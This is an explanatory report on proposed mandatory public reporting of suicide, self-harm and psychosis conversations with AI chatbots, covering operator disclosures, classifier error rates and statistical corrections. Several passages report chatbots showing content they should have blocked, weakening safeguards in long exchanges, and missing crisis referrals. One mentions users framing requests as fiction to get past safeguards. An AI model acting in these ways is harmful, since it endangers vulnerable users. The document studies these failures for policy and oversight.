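# Mandatory public reporting of mental health, self-harm and crisis conversations with AI chatbots

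## What is being asked for, and why

A proposed legal duty would require companies that offer AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, to report publicly on users' mental health conversations. They would have to publish regularly how often users talk to the chatbots about suicide, self-harm, psychosis and similar crises, and possibly how the chatbots respond. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's count (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*).

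A *sensitive conversation* is one that shows signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, mania, an eating disorder or heavy emotional dependence on the chatbot. The *operator* is the company that makes the chatbot available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. Operators have records of these conversations, and outsiders mostly do not. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes an "information asymmetry" between companies, which guard their data, and governments and independent researchers, who collect their own slowly and often indirectly. The Human Line Project, a Canadian group that gathers accounts of delusional episodes involving chatbots, has the largest collection of such chat logs outside company hands, which Mills Rodrigo put at almost 450 stories.

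### How an operator comes to know

A conversation with an online chatbot passes through the operator's computers, and the operator commonly stores it. Any count would be drawn from these logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists "data from real-world conversations" among the company's tools for measuring mental health risks, along with user research and artificial test cases.

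Staff could not read the chats of hundreds of millions of people, so operators use *classifiers*, software that sorts conversations automatically, for example by whether they show signs of suicidal intent. Some of this sorting happens during the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes classifiers that check ChatGPT's replies and block those that break its safety rules, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was starting to move some chats to a model that follows safety guidelines more consistently when it detected "signs of acute distress", according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). An operator that reroutes chats for this reason has already made the judgements needed for a public statistic, but it would still have to count them and find out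 how often they are right.

Human reviewers see far less. As of August 2025, a small team at OpenAI read the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm other people, and could ban an account or refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI described no such team for self-harm, and was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. The company defines each kind of sensitive conversation in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which outside mental health experts review.

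The operator's information is incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that its safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. The operator also sees only what the user types, so if someone stops writing, it cannot tell from the log whether that person found help, lost interest or died.

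### The basic measures

Suppose an operator handles 10,000 conversations in a week, and careful human readers would agree that 100 of them show suicidal thoughts. A classifier goes through all 10,000, with this (invented) result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows suicidal thoughts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share that really shows the sign in a given period: 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

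The *denominator* is the total that a count is divided by, here 10,000 conversations. If the 100 conversations came from 60 people, and the operator had 2,000 users that week, the same data give a prevalence of 1% among conversations and 3% among users. The length of the period also matters. A person who has one bad week in a year appears in the yearly count but in only one of the weekly counts. A small share of a very large denominator is still a lot of people. The newsletter Platformer applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, to 800 million users and got 1.2 million people.

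*Recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, which in the example is 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that belong to the category, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. *Specificity* is the share of conversations outside the category that the classifier does not flag, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%.

More than half of the flags in the example are wrong, even with a specificity of 99%, because the 1% of ordinary conversations flagged by mistake outnumber the 80% of worrying ones flagged correctly. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An operator that simply published its 179 flags would report a rate of 1.8%, nearly double the true figure. A more sensitive setting raises recall but lowers precision, and a stricter one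 does the reverse, so two companies with identical users could honestly publish quite different rates.

Even a perfect count of these conversations would not measure the harm chatbots cause. Many people would bring suicidal thoughts to a chatbot however it behaved, and the count would not separate them from people whose condition the chatbot made worse. Platformer compared OpenAI's figures with a National Alliance on Mental Illness estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

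### Three kinds of report, three kinds of reader

People who call for "reporting" can mean different documents. *Aggregate statistics* are counts and rates across many users, with no information about individuals. In an *incident report*, the operator tells an authority about one harmful event, such as a suicide attempt after long use of a chatbot. A *description of safety procedures* explains what the operator has arranged to do when a user is in danger, such as having the chatbot make a *crisis referral*, a message pointing the user to a helpline or other emergency support.

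Two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study in 2026 had very different reporting requirements. The House bill would have made operators publish quarterly figures, including how often the chatbot redirected users to mental health support, along with an anonymised catalogue of incidents. The Senate bill did not require quarterly figures, but would have given operators 15 days to tell the state's attorney general about any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency that they knew of and that was linked to the chatbot. Both bills required a procedure for users in crisis, and JCOTS suggested that any new bill should make operators publish their procedure prominently in plain language.

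Aggregate statistics, incident reports and published procedures each provide different information, so one cannot replace another. Only aggregate statistics, repeated over time, can show whether a problem is growing. An incident report can show step by step how a conversation went wrong, but even many such reports cannot establish a rate, because operators can report only the cases that reach them. A procedure published on a website does not show how often the chatbot follows it. Drafters sometimes mix these categories. One option in the JCOTS study is a duty to report "adverse incidents", and its first example is the number of crisis referrals. That number is an aggregate statistic, and in most referrals the chatbot is presumably doing what its operator intended.

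Who receives the information matters about as much as what is reported. Publication lets parents, journalists, clinicians and rival companies see the same figures, but it suits only material that cannot expose a user. A regulator, such as an attorney general or a health department, can receive the details of a single death in confidence and demand more if the account seems incomplete, but the public may never hear of it. Vetted researchers, whom an authority or institution has approved and bound to confidentiality, are a middle option. They could examine samples of conversations that no company should post online, check whether the classifier's flags are correct, and publish their findings without the chats.

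### Who is asking

The best-known call for regular publication came from Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI and left in late 2024. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler responded two weeks later in the *New York Times*. In the abridged reprint, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he asks OpenAI to support this claim with recurring reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly.

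OpenAI had released its first prevalence estimates the day before the essay appeared. Adler called them a "great first step" but objected that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted by Tangermann in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. The objection is strong because Altman claimed that things had improved, and a single week's prevalence cannot show whether they had.

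In an earlier post, Adler had also warned against relying on what companies choose to disclose, because they "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company" (quoted by Raicu in *About Chatbot Psychosis*). Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, observed that OpenAI's announcement had a subtitle about cutting unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The announcement fits Adler's warning only in part, since it also included the estimates that Platformer found "disturbingly large in absolute terms". But if Adler is right about the incentive, the case for voluntary reports is weaker, including for the ones Adler asked for, because a company that picks its own measures can stop reporting one when the results become unfavourable. Adler allowed that laws might be needed as well.

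Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, complained in a paper for Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI had not explained why it counted psychosis and self-harm but not other problems, such as substance abuse. It had also not described its method in detail or committed to a timetable, and it had cautioned that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. They asked for clear and consistent criteria, measures that the public can follow over time, independent audits, a public log of incidents and summary statistics on complaints. OpenAI's caution is reasonable because its definitions and tools keep changing, and it would make little sense to keep a poor classifier just to make the figures comparable. But unless some part of the measurement stays fixed, outsiders can't tell whether a change in the figures comes from users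 or from the software.

Clinicians have a different reason for wanting the data, which is to judge whether safeguards work. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist and researcher at Stanford, testified for a Washington State law that makes chatbots disclose that they are not human. Such disclosures are untested. Lin told Mills Rodrigo that the law would give people a chance to learn whether they work, but that "more data transparency from the big model companies" would allow better-informed decisions. Judging whether a notice or a break reminder helps requires knowing how often problems occurred before and after it was introduced. In Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Lin, William Agnew, Jared Moore and Desmond Ong propose mandatory reports on safety protocols and performance tests, and access for outside auditors. Their proposals do not mention prevalence. The American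 Medical Association has urged Congress to require safety monitoring and the reporting of adverse events, which is closer to the incident report.

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others demanding safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The news site Storyboard18 reported that the attorneys general wanted companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity breaches, and to let outside auditors publish their findings without the companies' approval.

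Investigations and lawsuits increased the pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits, a suit by Florida and an investigation by 42 states were under way by October. That month, eight more states sued under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and that OpenAI deceives adults. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for young users and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

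Anyone drafting a reporting law would have to decide which numbers operators must report, how operators must count them, who checks the count, and who can see the result.

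## What companies have published on their own

OpenAI's post of 27 October 2025 is the best-known set of figures that a chatbot company has volunteered about users in crisis. The company looked for signs of distress in three areas and estimated how common each was, both among ChatGPT users active in a given week and among messages:

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
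| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (the same) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (the same) |

OpenAI's two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure, 0.15%, covers only explicit signs of a plan or intention, while the message figure also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI did not report the share of users who express suicidal thoughts of any kind, which is presumably higher than 0.15%.

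The categories also overlap, since the same person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI acknowledged the overlap but did not give its size. The share of users with any of these signs is at most 0.37%, the sum of the three user figures. It could be as low as 0.15% if the suicide and reliance groups were the same people and included everyone with signs of psychosis.

The message figures are rounded, so a share printed as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. OpenAI called all the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially". Because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially.

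### From a percentage to a million people

OpenAI's post gave percentages but no head counts, so journalists calculated them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to 800 million weekly users. It arrived at 1.2 million people (0.15%) with suicidal planning or intent, the same number with heightened attachment, and 560,000 (0.07%) with signs of psychosis or mania.

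The article's arithmetic is right, but its wording omits some of OpenAI's caution. OpenAI described "potential suicidal planning or intent", while the article described conversations "that indicate plans to harm themselves". The article's subtitle also put the number of people showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm in the "millions". That is correct only if the two groups of 1.2 million are mostly different people, because the total would be just 1.2 million if they were the same people.

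The 1.2 million figure also covers only a single week. OpenAI did not publish how long the signs last in one user, so the total for a year might be close to 1.2 million or many times larger. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to a company figure cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the 2025 rate of 0.15%, a billion users would include 1.5 million people with these signs, but the rate may have changed.

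Counting messages rather than people gives another figure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reported that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, 0.05% is 9 million messages a week with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Describing the same problem as "0.05%", "1.2 million people" or "9 million messages" could give readers very different impressions of its size.

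### The claimed improvement

OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT was giving unsatisfactory responses 65–80% less often than before. By this it meant responses that "do not fully comply" with the behaviour its own guides describe, a category that presumably includes minor lapses as well as dangerous ones. It had measured the change in three ways:

| Area | Fall in poor responses, live traffic | Fall in poor responses, judged by clinicians | Good responses in automated tests, before and after |
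|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI compared the new version of GPT-5 with the 15 August 2025 version in both the live traffic and the automated tests. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model, and rated a little over 1,800 responses in all. Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had picked because models tend to fail on them. The company cautioned that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

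The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. For psychosis and mania, the clinicians found 39% fewer poor responses, while the failure rate in the automated test fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Different baselines and different conversations may explain much of that gap. All three methods showed an improvement, which is some evidence that the model really got better.

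OpenAI published only the relative change in poor responses in live traffic, without the starting rate. A fall of 65% could mean that poor responses went from 10% of the total to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Nobody outside the company could therefore work out how often ChatGPT still answered suicidal users badly in October 2025, and that rate matters more than the relative change for judging whether the product is safe.

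The clinicians did not always agree on what a good response looks like. Any two of them reached the same verdict in 71–77% of cases, whereas two people choosing between "good" and "bad" at random would agree about half the time. With this much disagreement, a company's figures for how well its chatbot responds depend partly on whose judgement it adopted.

OpenAI's safeguards are known to be weaker in long conversations. The company reported that its latest models stayed above 95% "reliability" on a new set of difficult long conversations, chosen because the models were likely to fail on them. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test and does not show how many real users have such conversations.

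### Undisclosed method, no timetable

OpenAI's post lacks a method and timetable, as the three former officials wrote for Georgetown Law. OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations it examined, their languages, or the kinds of account it included. It also did not disclose the precision or recall of its classifiers, or whether it had corrected the published percentages for false flags.

The criticism of OpenAI's choice of categories is slightly too strong. OpenAI said it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it argued that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. It gave no reason for omitting eating disorders or substance abuse, which was Georgetown's example. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI was adding alerts to parents about eating disorders by August 2026, so it must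 have had some way of detecting them by then and could presumably have counted them too.

Georgetown Law also questioned the role of the clinicians. OpenAI had drawn more than 170 of them from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. Those chosen wrote model answers, rated responses and advised on the company's approach. The former officials asked how independent these experts were, whether they could change anything when their advice conflicted with revenue, and whether the public would see their assessments.

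OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. These tests show how a new model handles a fixed set of hard cases. The number of users in crisis has to be measured separately, since it could rise even as a model's scores improve.

Platformer hoped OpenAI would release updated figures in "six months or a year" to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms the company was tracking. OpenAI does not seem to have published a second set of prevalence figures by December 2026, so its warning that later measurements might not be comparable is still untested.

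### People who read flagged chats

OpenAI has widened its use of human reviewers since August 2025, when it described a team that read chats only for threats to other people. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. OpenAI said that if its systems detected possible signs of self-harm on a linked teen account, a small, specially trained team would review the case. If the team found signs of acute distress, OpenAI said, it would alert the parents.

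Human reviewers probably can't keep up with these conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep pace with the disturbing material.

A small team could be enough to estimate a classifier's precision, because reviewers need to read only a random sample of the flagged chats. To help people in danger, they would have to read all the urgent ones, and quickly. OpenAI did not report in its October post how many real conversations people checked, or how often they disagreed with the classifier. The clinicians' ratings of 1,800 responses tested ChatGPT's answers, not whether the classifier had found the right users.

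### The report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teens averaged less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* presents "early progress" on the teen version of the chatbot, along with a college planner, flashcards and quizzes. The usage figures in the Reuters story cover time, breaks and schoolwork, but not how many teenagers talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

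Even if average use is 15 minutes, a few teenagers may use the chatbot very heavily. Two percent of a million teenagers is 20,000, and a psychiatrist would most want to know about these users. It is unclear from the Reuters story over what period OpenAI counted them. This matters because a teenager who spends three hours with the chatbot on one Sunday is in a different position from one who does so every night.

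OpenAI also says that teens who spend a long time in ChatGPT now get reminders to take a break more often than they used to. It reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison, this figure doesn't show the effect of the reminders, because many chats would end within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random share of long conversations and checking how many of those end just as soon.

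The denominator is also a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company places users in the teen version if they state an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The software can miss teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers sent about 1,000 messages in a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. If OpenAI's teen figures cover only the accounts it has identified as teens', they leave out teenagers who signed up as adults, who may well be the ones who wanted fewer restrictions.

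### An outside test in the same week

Fowler was writing about the work of the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The institute published its assessment on the same day as OpenAI's teen report. It tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August. In total, it ran more than 4,000 prompts.

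The parental alerts did badly. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for 15 minutes to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. According to Fowler, the whole programme of tests produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of earlier conversations about sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute took this as a sign that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

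OpenAI replied that the tests did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work. The company said that linked accounts and safety alerts can take hours to become active, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI has records of when each pair of accounts became active, when the software flagged a chat, and when the parent was alerted, which could settle the dispute.

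About a dozen accounts run by testers are enough to show that the alerts can fail, but too few to show how often they fail for real families. Testing before and after is stronger than a single round of tests, but any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT over the summer would also affect the comparison. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

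The reported rate of crisis referrals depends heavily on what counts as a referral. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teen version missed more than one in four of the referrals that the situation called for. According to Fowler, ChatGPT named a hotline in only 23% of its responses to prompts that clinical reviewers thought needed a crisis resource, down from 33% before the launch. It pointed to a specific medical or mental health professional in 58%, down from 68%, though it more often encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult. The institute presumably counted other kinds of help besides hotlines as referrals. An operator required to publish its "referral rate" could therefore choose a definition that gives 23% or one that gives about three times as much.

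### Studies of emotional use

Companies have explained their methods more fully in research papers than in announcements. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for emotional cues such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. The classifiers returned only labels, so the researchers did not have to read the chats. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users on their views of the chatbot.

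In a separate experiment, researchers randomly assigned close to 1,000 people to use ChatGPT over 28 days, either by text or in one of two voice versions, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot most reported more signs of dependence. Since participants chose how long to chat, this does not show that heavy use made them dependent; people who were already lonely may have used it more. The effects of voice were mixed and varied with how people felt at the start and how much they used it.

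The most important finding for public statistics is that a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. An average over all users would largely hide this group, while a count of messages would mostly reflect it and could rise or fall because a few thousand people changed their habits.

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and classified the messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. The sample excluded users who said they were under 18. The paper describes the classification in enough detail for others to criticise it. But the 1.9% is an unreliable guide to how common crisis conversations are, because the topic includes ordinary worries about friends or dating, and people may reveal a crisis while asking for help with something else, such as an essay or a medicine.

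Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* in June 2025. The study started with about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts and found 131,484, or 2.9%, in which people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. These included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

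Anthropic used a tool called Clio to do this without staff reading the chats. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model gives each group a title and a description. The tool drops groups that are too small, since they might identify an individual. Analysts see only the remaining groups. A company can learn a good deal about sensitive chats this way without exposing them. However, the method counts conversations and does not follow people, so it cannot show whether someone is becoming dependent over several months.

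Anthropic reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually to protect someone's wellbeing. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during a conversation, but the company cautioned that this does not prove any lasting benefit. The change may also partly reflect users saying thank you before they leave. The study did not report how common suicidal thoughts were.

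A later Anthropic study came closer to what a reporting law might require. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or decisions. They also estimated that roughly 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user and roughly 1 in 1,200 (about 0.08%) a severe attachment to Claude. OpenAI's figures for attachment are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Because the two companies' figures use different units, they can't be compared to determine which chatbot's users are more attached.

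Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and shows the user a banner with sources of help. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), which describes this system, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult extended conversations in testing, compared with 56% for an earlier model. Anthropic did not publish how often the banner appeared, though such a system could routinely record this.

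### The other companies

Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI have published no well-known equivalent of OpenAI's prevalence figures, though one may exist in a technical document or on a help page that few people have noticed. Without comparable figures from a second company, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's 0.15% is high or low for a chatbot. Rates might be much higher on a companion app like Character.AI than on a general assistant that many people use for work and homework.

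The gap also puts a price on candour. Platformer's article had "the chatbot mental health crisis" in its headline, and every prevalence figure for chatbots in it came from OpenAI. A rival that published nothing could not appear in that calculation. A duty that applied to all large operators would remove this disadvantage, though the figures would remain hard to compare as long as each company chose its own categories and units:

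| Publication | Category | Unit counted | Denominator | Method disclosed | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Psychosis or mania; suicide and self-harm; emotional reliance | Users and messages | Users active in a week; messages | In part; no sample size or error rates | No second set known |
| OpenAI's teen report, October 2026 | Time spent; breaks after a reminder | Teens; conversations | Teen users; teen conversations with a reminder | Few details reported | First of its kind |
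| Phang and colleagues, 2025 | Emotional cues, including dependence | Conversations and users | Over 3 million conversations | Yes | Not known |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | Messages | Sample from about 1.1 million conversations | Yes | Not known |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Support, advice, companionship | Conversations | About 4.5 million conversations | Yes | Not with the same categories |
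| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Severe vulnerability; severe attachment | Conversations | About 1.5 million conversations | Yes | Not known |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Character.AI | No well-known prevalence figures | – | – | – | – |

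## How accurately crisis conversations can be counted

OpenAI has not disclosed its error rates, which matter because the signs it counts are rare. When only about one user in 700 shows a sign in a given week, even a small error rate can double or quadruple the published figure.

Imagine a chatbot with 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500, or 0.15%, really show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The operator's classifier has a recall of 90%, so it finds 1,350 of them. How many other people it flags depends on its specificity:

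| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Total flagged | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 99.5% | 1,350 | about 4,990 | about 6,340 | 0.63% | 21% |

The users are the same in both rows, but an operator using the second classifier would report a rate nearly three times as high as an operator using the first, and more than four times the true rate.

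Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about as many false detections as true ones. Missed cases distort the estimate less, because a labeller with 90% recall misses only a tenth of the true cases, while false flags can outnumber true ones many times over.

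### Correcting the count

An operator that knows its error rates can work backwards to the truth. The flagged share has two parts, the real cases that the classifier catches and the ordinary users it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language models that label text in place of people:

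true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If specificity is 99.9%, the numerator is 0.0023485 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0013485 and the denominator is 0.899, which gives 0.0015, or 0.15%. If specificity is 99.5%, the numerator is 0.0013425 and the denominator is 0.895, which also gives 0.15%. Both operators get the correct rate even though their flagged rates are very different.

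Operators need to know their specificity very precisely, though. If the first operator believes it is 99.85% when it is really 99.9%, the formula gives 0.09%. If it believes 99.95%, the formula gives 0.21%. Errors in recall matter less, and if the same operator assumes 80% when the true figure is 90%, it still gets 0.17%. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 15,000 randomly chosen users who are not in crisis.

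The correction can also fail. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier with an estimated specificity of 96.8%, and sets the result to zero whenever the flagged rate is below 3.2%, because false positives alone would produce that many flags. Such a classifier could not distinguish a rate of 0.15% from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a classifier is little better than guessing.

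A cheaper method is to have people read a random sample of the flagged chats for each count. Suppose reviewers read the chats of 1,000 of the 2,350 flagged users and confirm 57%, give or take three points. The operator then knows that its classifier found about 1,350 real cases, with a margin of about 70, without needing to know the classifier's specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, takes a similar approach. At a prevalence near one in a thousand, its correction would be "meaningless" unless specificity was almost perfect, so the study applies it only within a subset of reports where the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher.

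The classifier in the example also missed 150 cases among 997,650 unflagged users, or about one in 6,650. Reviewers who read the chats of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find none. When a check of *n* people finds no cases, statisticians put the upper limit for the true rate at about 3/*n*, so there could still be as many as 3,000 missed people, twice the total number of real cases. Recall is therefore the harder error rate to establish, although a mistake in it distorts the count less.

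Pinterest deals with rarity by sampling unevenly. Its software scores each item for risk, and the company draws more of its daily sample from items that score high and that many people saw. It then weights the results to correct for this, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. A language model labels the sample, and human experts check the model's work. A chatbot operator could use the same method to focus its review on conversations just below the flagging threshold. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year, but it keeps the absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential.

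### People, conversations, messages and weeks

Crisis figures depend on whether a company counts users, conversations or messages. Someone who sends 40 messages about suicide in a single chat counts as one user, one conversation and 40 messages. Someone who mentions suicide in one message in each of four chats counts as one user, four conversations and four messages. A message count could also fall because the chatbot started ending such conversations sooner, even if just as many people raised the subject.

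Error rates also depend on the unit being counted, such as messages or users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary messages, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 25 ordinary messages in a week has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag, and a user who sends 100 has a chance of nearly 10%. An operator that tested its classifier on single messages therefore can't use those error rates to correct a count of users. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, could offer its own correction only as a rough illustration because its recall of about 20% applied to whole patterns of failure, while its flags applied to single turns. It also warns that a rate near zero from a checker with such low recall is almost no evidence of the true rate.

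Weekly figures cannot be added up into a yearly total because some people are counted in more than one week. If 1,500 people show signs in each of 52 weeks, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1,500 to 78,000 people. To find the real number, the operator would have to keep a very sensitive record linking each account's flags over the whole year. False flags would also build up over the year. With a weekly specificity of 99.9%, about 5% of ordinary users would be falsely flagged at least once if the mistakes fell at random.

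The definition of a sign matters as much as the unit. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit posts labelled by clinicians and separated active suicidal thoughts, with a stated intent, method or preparation, from passive ones, such as wishing to be dead. Its 600 test posts received 65 active labels and 81 passive ones, so counting both gives more than twice the total for active thoughts alone. The posts came largely from crisis forums, and the ratio among chatbot users may be quite different. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) put both kinds into one category of suicidal ideation and added categories that OpenAI did not report, including panic attacks, violent thoughts and substance abuse. An operator that used this scheme would publish a much larger "crisis" figure than OpenAI's even if its users were no worse off.

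### Fiction, research and worried friends

A novelist writing a suicide scene, a student researching self-harm and a father asking how to talk to his suicidal daughter may all use the same words as a person in danger. Whether flagging them is an error depends on what the operator is trying to count. Byun and colleagues labelled only the writer's own experiences, so a post about a friend's suicide attempt did not count.

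The classifier behind Anthropic's crisis banner for Claude flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. This makes sense for a banner, since a novelist who sees one unnecessarily loses very little. But a published count of banners would include conversations about fiction, so it could not be compared directly with a figure like OpenAI's for users who show signs of suicidal intent.

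Leaving out all fiction would undercount crisis conversations, because some people write about themselves through a character, or say a question is for a story in order to get past the safeguards. Anthropic treats fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous in its tests. An operator could report ambiguous conversations separately, which would at least show outsiders how much of the total depends on them.

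### Other languages and long conversations

Most evidence on these classifiers concerns English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) covers the detection of depression and suicidal thoughts in six languages, including Bengali and Thai, and describes languages other than English as underexplored.

The results from other languages are uneven. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), several models labelled all or nearly all of the calls "at-risk". Their recall was close to 100%, but only 34–37% of their flags were right. A model that flags every call has a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero, which makes the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula zero, so its count can't be corrected. The study found that translating the calls into English could preserve performance. Translation might therefore be a practical workaround, but only if it keeps the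 signs of danger.

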